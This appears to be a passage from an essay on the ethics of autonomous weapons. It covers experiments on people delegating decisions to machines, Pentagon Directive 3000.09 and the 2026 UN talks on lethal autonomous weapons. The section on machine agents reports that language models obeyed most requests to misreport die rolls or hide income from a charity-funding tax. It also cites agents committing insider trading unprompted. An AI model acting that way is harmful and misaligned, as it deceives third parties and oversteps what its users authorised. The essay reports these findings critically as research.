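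The officer cannot say the same about the surrendering crew. They were the aircraft's target rather than bystanders, and nobody may attack people who have surrendered, however much good it would do. She could not permissibly have judged in favour of killing them. She did judge it permissible to run a small risk of killing such people by mistake, but her reasons concerned the other tanks.

A person can be responsible for a death without having judged that the killing was acceptable. A careful driver who takes his daughter to school in fog accepts a small risk of killing a pedestrian. If he hits one, he may have to answer for it, and he will probably feel that he must, even if he drove as well as anyone could. But he never judged that it was acceptable to kill the pedestrian to get his daughter to school on time.

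The transmission reply requires someone to have judged the killing, so answering for a risk is not enough. The passengers killed by the first bomb at Grdelica were in much the same position as the crew under the tarpaulin. NATO had reasons for attacking the bridge and had run the risk that a train would come, whether or not anyone had thought about it. But when the airman launched the second bomb, he knew the train was there, so that launch called for a judgment about the people on it, whether or not he made one.

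## Experiments on people who act through machines they have instructed

The officer in the valley has to make her judgments by six o'clock. The transmission reply depends on the assumption that she judges about as well while giving instructions as she would on the ridge with a tank in front of her. Researchers have tested something close to this assumption on several thousand people, most of them Americans recruited online. The participants' decisions affected only simulated comfort, lottery tickets and small sums of money. Some experiments found that people behave better when they instruct a machine in advance, while others found that they behave much worse.

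### Air conditioning and lottery tickets

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, studied small choices in a simulated car. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People*, 96 people took part in the first experiment, each playing with three others. When the car stopped, the players decided simultaneously, without talking, whether to run the air conditioning. Running it was more comfortable, but leaving it off was better for the environment. The game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by being selfish whatever the others do, but all of them do worse if everyone is selfish than if everyone cooperates. Half the participants chose at each stop, and half programmed a self-driving car to choose for them. Over ten rounds, those who programmed the car were more likely to leave the air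 conditioning off.

According to the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, the researchers had expected machine representatives to make people more selfish, as earlier work on people who act through human intermediaries had suggested. They found the opposite, and they explain it by what is on a person's mind when she decides. A driver who feels hot at a red light reaches for the air conditioning switch. Someone programming the car beforehand is not hot yet, so she gives less weight to the immediate reward and more to the wider goal.

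Carne's *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* describes the full series of five experiments, with 1,225 participants. The effect also appeared in an abstract game without cars, and it persisted when participants could reprogram the car during the game. If that holds for weapons, the officer could keep the ability to recall her aircraft without losing the benefit of having decided early. The results also give some support to MacIntosh's view that a person may think more clearly when planning than she will later.

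The benefit may have little to do with machines. *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2017) reports an experiment that separated acting through a machine from deciding in advance. Participants were told that another player had 20 lottery tickets and would offer them some. A computer script made the offers, which were always unfair, at two or three tickets. In one game, refusing an offer left both players with nothing. In the other, the player who made the offer kept his share even if it was refused, so a refusal was only symbolic.

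Of the 145 participants, 49 answered each offer when it came, 48 told a computer agent beforehand which offers to accept, and 48 gave such instructions to a human representative. Across the two games, they accepted 53 per cent of the unfair offers when they dealt with the other player directly, 37 per cent through the computer and 38 per cent through the representative. Deciding in advance therefore seems to have made people accept fewer unfair offers, whether a computer or a person carried out the decision. De Melo and colleagues suggest that people who have to say how they would respond to every possible offer want their answers to be consistent, so they rely on a norm such as fairness.

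With fewer than 50 people in each group, this is modest evidence, but it fits other research. Economists sometimes ask players to commit in advance to a response for each situation they might face. De Melo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which this method made people offer more and reject unfair offers more often. They also cite an experiment that found no difference, and another in which people programmed negotiating agents to be more demanding than they themselves were in person. The more recent *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that groups facing a shared risk cooperated more when artificial agents played for them, although participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people would.

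In the lottery game, the fairer decisions were also harsher. When a refusal meant that both players lost their tickets, the people who decided in advance were punishing a stranger for being greedy. Leveringhaus worries that an officer who sends an autonomous weapon gives up the chance to relent, and these participants did let fewer people off. But accepting a bad offer also gave the participant some tickets, so the experiment cannot show whether those who accepted were merciful or just wanted the tickets.

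### A die worth a few cents

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched a die roll on a screen and reported the number, earning one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35. Reporting ten sixes would have earned 60 cents, so the most anyone could gain by cheating was 25 cents.

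The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple computer program, in one of three ways, to report for them.

| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Participants | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | True reports throughout | 152 | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls | Six true rules | 142 | About 75% |
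| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program | The set of true reports | 150 | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | The accuracy end of the dial | 153 | About 15% |

In a second study, with 801 people, participants in the three delegation groups could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever form of instruction they had, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first study.

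Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort at seeing themselves, or being seen by others, as dishonest. Turning a dial towards profit can earn someone the same money as writing "if the die shows one, report six", without requiring them to put the lie into words. A separate group of participants mostly predicted correctly what each set of example reports would make the program do, so the people who chose among those sets were not simply confused.

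The 15 per cent figure for the dial needs careful reading, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. People choosing at random would have picked that setting about 14 per cent of the time. Choosing the setting next to it counted as partial cheating, even though this would have added only about four cents to a person's earnings if the settings were evenly spaced. The researchers partly addressed this problem by repeating the analysis with the size of the reported numbers instead of the three categories, and their main findings held. They also got similar results after changing the labels on the dial. Even so, people can drift into slight dishonesty more easily with a dial than with a list of six rules.

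### Deciding early and saying plainly

The two lines of research conflict less than their headline results suggest. De Melo and colleagues mostly compare deciding beforehand with deciding on the spot, and their participants had to say what the agent should do. Köbis and colleagues also compare different forms of instruction. Everyone who instructed the program did so before it reported anything, so deciding early cannot explain why honesty fell from 75 per cent with rules to 15 per cent with a dial. A more likely explanation is that the dial let people be vague about what they wanted.

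Vagueness does not explain all of the dishonesty, though. People who wrote explicit rules were less honest than people who reported the rolls themselves, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Writing a rule for each roll is very close to what the participants did with the lottery tickets, but there it was associated with better behaviour.

One possible explanation is that deciding early removes the pressure people would feel in the moment. In the car, that pressure was a temptation to be comfortable. With the die, it may have been a pull towards honesty, since a person who reports the rolls herself has to look at a one and say six, perhaps several times, while a person who writes rules does it once with no roll in front of her. If so, instructing a machine beforehand helps when the pressure would have led people to act badly, but does harm when it would have restrained them. A gunner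 on the ridge feels both kinds of pressure. She may be frightened or angry, which makes her more likely to fire when she should not, and she may be reluctant to kill a man she can see. The officer at six o'clock feels much less of either pressure.

Each form of instruction has a military counterpart. An Aegis captain who enters a doctrine statement is writing rules, designers who train a target profile on photographs are choosing examples, and an order to keep the enemy off a bridge sets a goal. Suppose an officer's weapon had a dial running from "spare civilians" to "destroy every tank". She might never write "attack the tank even if a family is standing next to it", but she might well turn the dial two notches towards the tanks after a bad night. That setting could then cause the weapon to attack a tank next to a family, even though she had never considered such a case.

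This is a problem for premise 3 of the transmission reply, that someone decided with good reason to attack whatever met the mission parameters. If the officer used the dial to avoid deciding how many civilian deaths she would accept, she made no judgment on that question for the weapon to transmit. A defender could reply that she knew roughly what the dial did, just as people in the experiment could predict roughly what the example reports would do, so she accepted the deaths without saying so. That is probably true of some users. But then the weapon transmits a judgment that she was unwilling to state, and her unwillingness is some reason to doubt that the judgment was good.

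### Machines that comply and people who refuse

Köbis and colleagues also tested how agents responded to dishonest instructions. They asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary English for both a person and a large language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them, which was about the same as with explicit rules. The researchers found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. They then paid another 975 participants to act as the human agents and follow the instructions.

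When the people writing the instructions wanted full cheating, the models GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent. Many of the human agents reported honestly instead, although it cost them money. The difference between human and machine agents remained when the researchers swapped their instructions, so it was not caused by people writing differently to machines.

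The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax on earnings. The tax went to the Red Cross, so cheating cost a charity money. The models obeyed about 60 per cent of the requests to hide all income. Across the two experiments, the human agents obeyed only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating. This time people did ask machines for slightly more dishonesty than they asked of human agents. On average, they intended machines to declare 83 per cent of their income and human agents to declare 85 per cent.

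Warnings reduced the models' obedience but seldom ended it. In the die experiment, every model except GPT-4 still cheated in most cases after a general reminder about fairness. The most effective message was a flat ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the writer's instructions. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may refuse more often. Even so, the need for such a specific ban is a problem for weapon planners, because they can forbid an act by name only if they have thought of it.

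Premise 4 requires such obedience of a tool. A machine that does what its user wants 98 times in 100 adds little of its own, and in that sense it transmits her judgment better than a person would, whether that judgment is good or bad. The human agents who refused were like a clerk in Robillard's office building who puts down her pencil, or a lieutenant who will not carry out an unlawful order. If an army replaces its lieutenants with obedient machines, the quality of its attacks depends more on the person giving the instructions.

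### How far the results reach

None of these experiments involved soldiers or weapons. The one closest to a lethal decision concerned cars that might hit pedestrians. Blumenthal (2021), in *What Might Sheep and Driverless Cars Have in Common*, reports that participants could program their car to hit a wall instead, at some risk to themselves. When the researchers told them that their peers were more likely to make this sacrifice, the share willing to make it rose by about two-thirds. The danger was imaginary, so participants risked nothing real by choosing the wall. Still, the result suggests that what others have programmed influences people who program a machine to make a moral choice. An officer whose colleagues all set wide target criteria might therefore set wide criteria too. Experience can also change people's instructions. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that people who had dealt with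 an artificial negotiating agent often changed their minds dramatically about which tactics were acceptable.

We cannot use the percentages from the die experiments to estimate how often officers would give bad instructions. Someone who cheats a researcher out of 25 cents may be scrupulous about people's lives, and soldiers have training and military courts that online volunteers lack. Officers also face much stronger temptations, since a looser instruction might protect their own troops. The ranking of the forms of instruction is more likely to apply to officers than the percentages are, because a person can avoid saying what she wants whether she wants money or a destroyed tank. To find out, researchers would have to give officers the same targeting problem with several forms of instruction, such as written rules and a dial, and compare what they asked for with what they did when they chose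 each target themselves.

The experiments also tested a narrower kind of judgment than the officer needs. A die has six faces, and a player with 20 tickets can make at most 21 different offers, including none. Participants could consider every case before giving their instructions, so the experiments tested only whether they were willing to do the right thing. The officer may be willing and still leave out of the instructions the leaflets that tell crews to surrender with their guns pointing backwards. De Melo and colleagues think that programming improves decisions because it makes people consider all the situations that might arise, which nobody could do in the valley.

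### Plain-language orders to drones

The Pentagon wants commanders to be able to instruct weapons in ordinary language, as the participants instructed the language models. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a contest with $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by groups of uncrewed vehicles. The unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, is running the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The software must work with vehicles from different makers, and NextGen Defense reports that the fleet must also combine its data and coordinate in real time.

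At present, troops may need a trained operator for each drone or robot boat. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* reports that the Pentagon wants any service member to be able to command them in plain English. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the DAWG, told Defense One (2026) that orders should express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", without making people click through menus or program behaviours.

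SpaceX and the artificial intelligence company xAI are taking part in the Pentagon's $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, according to DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Miller (2026), in *OpenAI Ventures into Military Tech with Drone Control Challenge*, writes that OpenAI is working with two defence companies the Pentagon selected, but only on converting spoken commands. The contest was to last six months. The announcement and early coverage describe what the Pentagon wants but include no test results, and TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* noted that swarms remained largely unproven in combat.

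Instructions in plain language can be exact. Donovan's constraints and timing are mission parameters by another name, and "destroy tanks on the valley road before noon, but none within 300 metres of a house" is about as exact as anything the officer could enter in a menu. In the die experiment, people who wrote in ordinary English asked for about as much cheating as people who wrote rules, and far less than people who used a dial. But Donovan's "desired effects" are goals, and the same software would presumably accept "keep their armour away from the bridge". A tired officer may prefer that shorter order.

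With the shorter order, the software has to decide what counts as armour, how near is too near and whether to attack a recovery vehicle that has come to tow a wreck. A lieutenant would also have to decide these things, but he would share much of the officer's training. A language model may infer her wishes correctly in ordinary cases. If it infers them wrongly, the drones will follow a rule she never saw, because nobody wrote it down.

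Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people easily claim they did not know how the machine would interpret their instructions. An orchestrator could follow that advice by turning the officer's order into explicit rules and showing them to her before launch. She would then have to accept or change a rule such as "attack recovery vehicles within two kilometres of the bridge". This would bring her instruction closer to the rules in the die experiment, though approving a rule takes less thought than writing one. The Patriot crew also had to give approval, and they gave it for a target shown as an icon on a screen.

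Showing the officer the rules helps only if the software follows them. Köbis and colleagues cite research showing that language-model agents seeking profit may engage in insider trading without being told to. Those agents weren't controlling weapons, but if an orchestrator pursued its goal in a similar way and sent the drones after a convoy outside the valley, premise 4 would be false for that attack, however clearly the officer had worded her order.

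## The Pentagon directive and the UN text: limits on time, area and targets

Any US military weapon that selects its own targets comes under a policy the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, relies on something like the transmission reply. It lets a weapon attack without further orders as long as people have exercised judgment over its design and use and it stays within what they intended. In September 2026, states meeting at the United Nations agreed on a text with a similar basis, after arguing about whether a judgment made before launch is enough.

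### A formation of tanks or a model of tank

The directive separates autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by what an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. The officer in the valley sent her aircraft after any tank that came, so it was working as an autonomous weapon. It would have been working as a semi-autonomous one if she had sent it after four tanks that a scout had just reported. The Pentagon's main distinction therefore matches almost exactly the distinction between particular and general judgments.

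The directive requires more approval for weapons on the general side of the line. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them by firing at incoming objects. Patriot would probably be exempt, although such a review might have caught the fault in its criteria before the army used them over Kuwait. The army would still have to test Patriot and watch for changes in its surroundings that called for more tests.

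Missiles that find their target after launch also count as semi-autonomous, as long as crews use tactics to "maximize the probability" that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. The directive sets no minimum for that probability. A captain firing the Tomahawk anti-ship missile could have done everything possible to keep other ships out of the seeker's view and still had poor odds, because the target could move a long way during the flight.

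The directive does not apply to mines, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, adds that the policy does not cover the CIA, which has been active in using armed drones abroad.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let its users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association both criticised the Pentagon for leaving the term as unclear as it was in 2012. The omission was probably deliberate. According to CNAS (2023), the phrase has been a centrepiece of the American position at the UN, and changing it would have been very significant.

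The Pentagon directive is plainly written so that some autonomous weapons can meet its requirement for judgment over the use of force. None could if that meant judgment about each strike, so the directive must permit more general judgments, but it gives no indication of how general they may be. The requirement applies to a weapon's design, so a weapon can comply even if its user never exercises the judgment it allows. However, a separate rule requires the user to employ the weapon with appropriate care and obey the law of war.

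The Pentagon directive requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete its engagements within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If the enemy has jammed its radio link, it cannot get that input and must end the engagement.

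This supports premise 4 of the transmission reply, because a weapon that complies with the rule does not apply the officer's decision at times or in places that the decision didn't cover. But the rule sets no maximum, so if she intends the aircraft to hunt for six days, six days is consistent with her intentions. It is also unclear whether "intentions" means the limits she entered or the purpose behind them. If her side gives up the bridge at nine, a strike at half past ten is within her limits but no longer serves her purpose. The first meaning is more likely, because the rule also mentions other environmental and operational constraints, and engineers can test whether a weapon stays within set limits much more easily than whether it serves a purpose.

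The directive treats unforeseen facts much as Robillard does. Its definition of "failure" lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" alongside coding errors and jamming. The department must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which under the definition does not mean the lowest possible risk. The directive gives no figure, and the department's head of research oversees the setting of minimum thresholds. In Simpson and Müller's terms, officials still have to choose the tolerance level.

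Operators must also have clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for artificial intelligence call for the ability to switch off deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. Neither rule requires anyone to be watching, so the officer could have an off switch but no reason to press it, because she did not know that the crew were surrendering.

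### What the UN group agreed

The UN text comes from a group of governmental experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the protocol on mines. According to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026), the convention's 128 parties agreed on "elements of an instrument" during the night of 4 September 2026. These elements are material for a possible treaty and are not yet binding.

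The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Before the group adopted its report, the United Nations recorded how the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, understood the final version. In his reading, a weapon that picks its own targets from a class is autonomous, while a formation counts as a specific group if the attackers have identified it themselves. The Pentagon draws the same distinction, but the UN text applies it to what a weapon can do, and the Pentagon applies it to what the department intends the weapon to do. A missile that could hunt for any ship might therefore be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon directive and autonomous under the UN text.

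The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes the chair's summary of the adopted elements. The elements require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and they list measures for exercising both. They also require that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

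Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia, among others, insisted on weakening the text. The final version has no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, to ethical considerations, or to design and development. The removal of the first four terms matters most for the transmission reply, because if the officer cannot predict what a learned target profile will respond to, and nobody can explain it to her afterwards, she has little ground for saying that it acted on her reasons. The requirement to understand anticipated effects partly makes up for this loss, but she can know roughly what a weapon will hit without knowing why.

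### The argument over judging in advance

In the final week, the delegates argued about the transmission reply, although none of them called it that. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, covers part of the debate. The wording on screen at the time let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of the attack that the attack would comply with the law.

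Israel thought even this was too strict, because it might require a human determination for each use. It argued that people can exercise judgment through a system's design, its operational parameters, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. Norway agreed that a determination before activation can be enough, but not always, because the duty of constant care requires attackers to reassess as circumstances change. It wanted people to "retain the capacity to give effect to such judgments".

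Singapore objected to a similar Irish proposal, which would have required that capacity throughout the weapon's operation. It argued that an air-defence system may have only seconds, too few for anyone to intervene usefully. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway answered that people must be able to apply a judgment to the weapon at the moment the law requires one, but that it was not asking for constant control.

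Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. If the text required only care, a commander who had judged diligently before launch would have done her duty whatever the weapon could do afterwards. The Rendulic rule raises the same difficulty for an officer who launches a weapon she cannot recall.

Finland also claimed that a weapon's own software can abort an attack after people no longer can. That is true, and it would save a crew showing a white flag if the designers had programmed the software to recognise one. But the software would be applying a condition that somebody had set earlier. The condition makes that person's judgment more detailed but doesn't let anyone reconsider it.

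The measures under discussion included limits on target types, duration and geographical scope, a rule against the weapon changing its parameters unless a human made or authorised the change, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out that none of them specified a maximum area or time. Even so, Canada, Israel and Finland wanted to treat the measures as examples rather than obligations, and China wanted to keep the limits on target types and drop those on duration and area. The UN's disarmament office lists a revised draft dated 3 September (UNODA, 2026), so the adopted wording may differ from the text delegates debated.

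Türkiye, at least, joined the consensus on the understanding that it could keep relying on earlier human decisions. It stated for the record that one provision did not rule out autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being".

### Two more years

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's Review Conference in November would turn the elements into law. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's members, or 55 per cent. Austria warned that another mandate for discussion would settle none of the questions the experts had left open.

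The convention works by consensus, however, so a majority is not enough. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It also argued that these weapons could reduce harm. The United States opposes new binding rules because it considers existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

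The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. A News reports that the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and will recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity, according to A News. In October, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument.

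The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, and autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defines the second kind as weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. The quoted words echo the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The ICRC wants restrictions on the remaining autonomous weapons, above all on the types of objects they may attack.

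Its reasons are mostly practical. It finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which a weapon that targets people would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons. It does not argue that the weapons lack reasons of their own. In the September debate it even accepted that the law need not require direct control over a weapon, as long as people control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The proposed ban would not cover the officer's aircraft, because its target profile is a tank, even though it kills the three soldiers inside the tank. The right-reasons objection applies to their deaths as much as to the death of a man whom a weapon identifies by his outline.

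### What each kind of limit does

A time limit stops people from relying on an outdated judgment. Suppose events that remove the officer's reason for the whole mission, such as a retreat from the bridge, happen at random about once every twelve hours. The chance that her reason still holds *t* hours after launch is e^(−*t*/12). At half past ten, four and a half hours after launch, it is about 69 per cent. If she had to renew the mission every hour, and checked the news each time, the last renewal would have been at ten and the chance would be about 96 per cent.

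An hourly limit is better than a six-hour one only if the person renewing it checks the situation each time instead of renewing out of habit. Even then, it does little about facts that arise minutes before a strike and concern a single tank. The time limits on scattered mines involve no such checking.

A limit on area keeps the weapon where the officer has studied the roads and knows who lives there. But unlike a fence around a minefield, a line in a computer's map doesn't keep other people out. A small area also can't make up for a long mission. If ten vehicles an hour use the valley road, an aircraft watching even a short stretch of it will see about sixty in six hours.

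Limits on types of targets stay reliable for longer. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become targets only through their use, purpose or location, and they can stop being targets before the weapon arrives. The working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A tank does not lose its military status like this within a few hours. The restriction would also have barred autonomous weapons from attacking the Grdelica bridge, which NATO targeted because it believed supplies were crossing it.

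The restriction covers the object, however, not the people in or near it. A tank is still military by nature when its crew are surrendering or an ambulance is parked beside it.

Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which the chair had removed and Denmark was glad to see go. Norway suggested that after a certain number of attacks, someone should have to authorise any more. This would help most when the target profile is faulty, because weapons with the same profile repeat the same mistake. A cap of two strikes would let someone look at the wreckage before a third, but it would not protect the people in the first two vehicles.

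The rule against a weapon changing its own parameters ensures that the general judgment remains the one a person made. Israel objected that software may lawfully update itself within limits people have set, and some updates would surely be harmless or even make a weapon more cautious. But if a weapon could widen its own target profile, the officer's description would no longer determine whom it killed.

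Deactivation is the only one of these measures that lets a later judgment replace an earlier one. Its value depends on whether someone learns new facts in time, as it did at Grdelica. China mentioned small weapons that deactivate themselves when they lose contact. Such a weapon never attacks while out of contact with its user, but an enemy can switch it off by jamming the link.

### Tanks, one valley, six hours

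Suppose tanks in the valley threaten the bridge, and the officer launches eight of her aircraft together with orders to destroy tanks there until noon. The army has tested the aircraft, and the senior officials have approved them. The table shows when the directive, and the UN measures in the form delegates debated in September, would require somebody to decide again before an attack.

| Time | What happens | Directive 3000.09 | UN measures as debated |
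|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | The officer launches | Human decision | Human decision |
| 7:30 | Two tanks are burning and a third appears | None | None, unless there is a cap on engagements |
| 9:00 | Her side gives up the bridge | None | None |
| 9:40 | A tank leaves the valley with an aircraft behind it | Stop or ask | New decision to extend the area |
| 10:25 | A crew surrender and nobody on her side sees it | None | None |
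| 11:15 | The software finds fuel trucks and could add them to its targets | Stop or ask | New decision to change the target profile |
| 12:00 | Three aircraft are still searching | Stop or ask | New decision to extend the time |

After launch, new decisions come only when an aircraft would otherwise exceed its limits on time, area or targets. A machine can detect when that is about to happen. The events at 9:00 and 10:25 bear much more directly on whether the killing is justified, but they occur well within all three limits.

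The retreat and the surrender differ in law. An enemy tank remains a lawful target after the retreat from the bridge, so even if the officer hears about the retreat at once, no rule obliges her to call the aircraft back. She would do so only because her own reason for the attack no longer applied. The surrender makes an attack unlawful. If a scout reported it at 10:26 and she had a working link, the duty to cancel attacks would require her to call the aircraft back, and Norway's amendment would have required her to have some means of doing that. With no scout, none of these texts would lead to a new decision before the aircraft dived.

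The officer can change this, since both texts let her side decide how large the limits are. If she had set a limit of one hour instead of six, the aircraft would have had to stop at seven, and every hour after that, unless she renewed the order. At ten she would have had to decide whether to keep destroying tanks that no longer threatened a bridge her army held. She might well have stopped, which would have spared the crew who surrendered at 10:25. If she had renewed the order, the crew would have been no safer, because at ten they had not yet surrendered.
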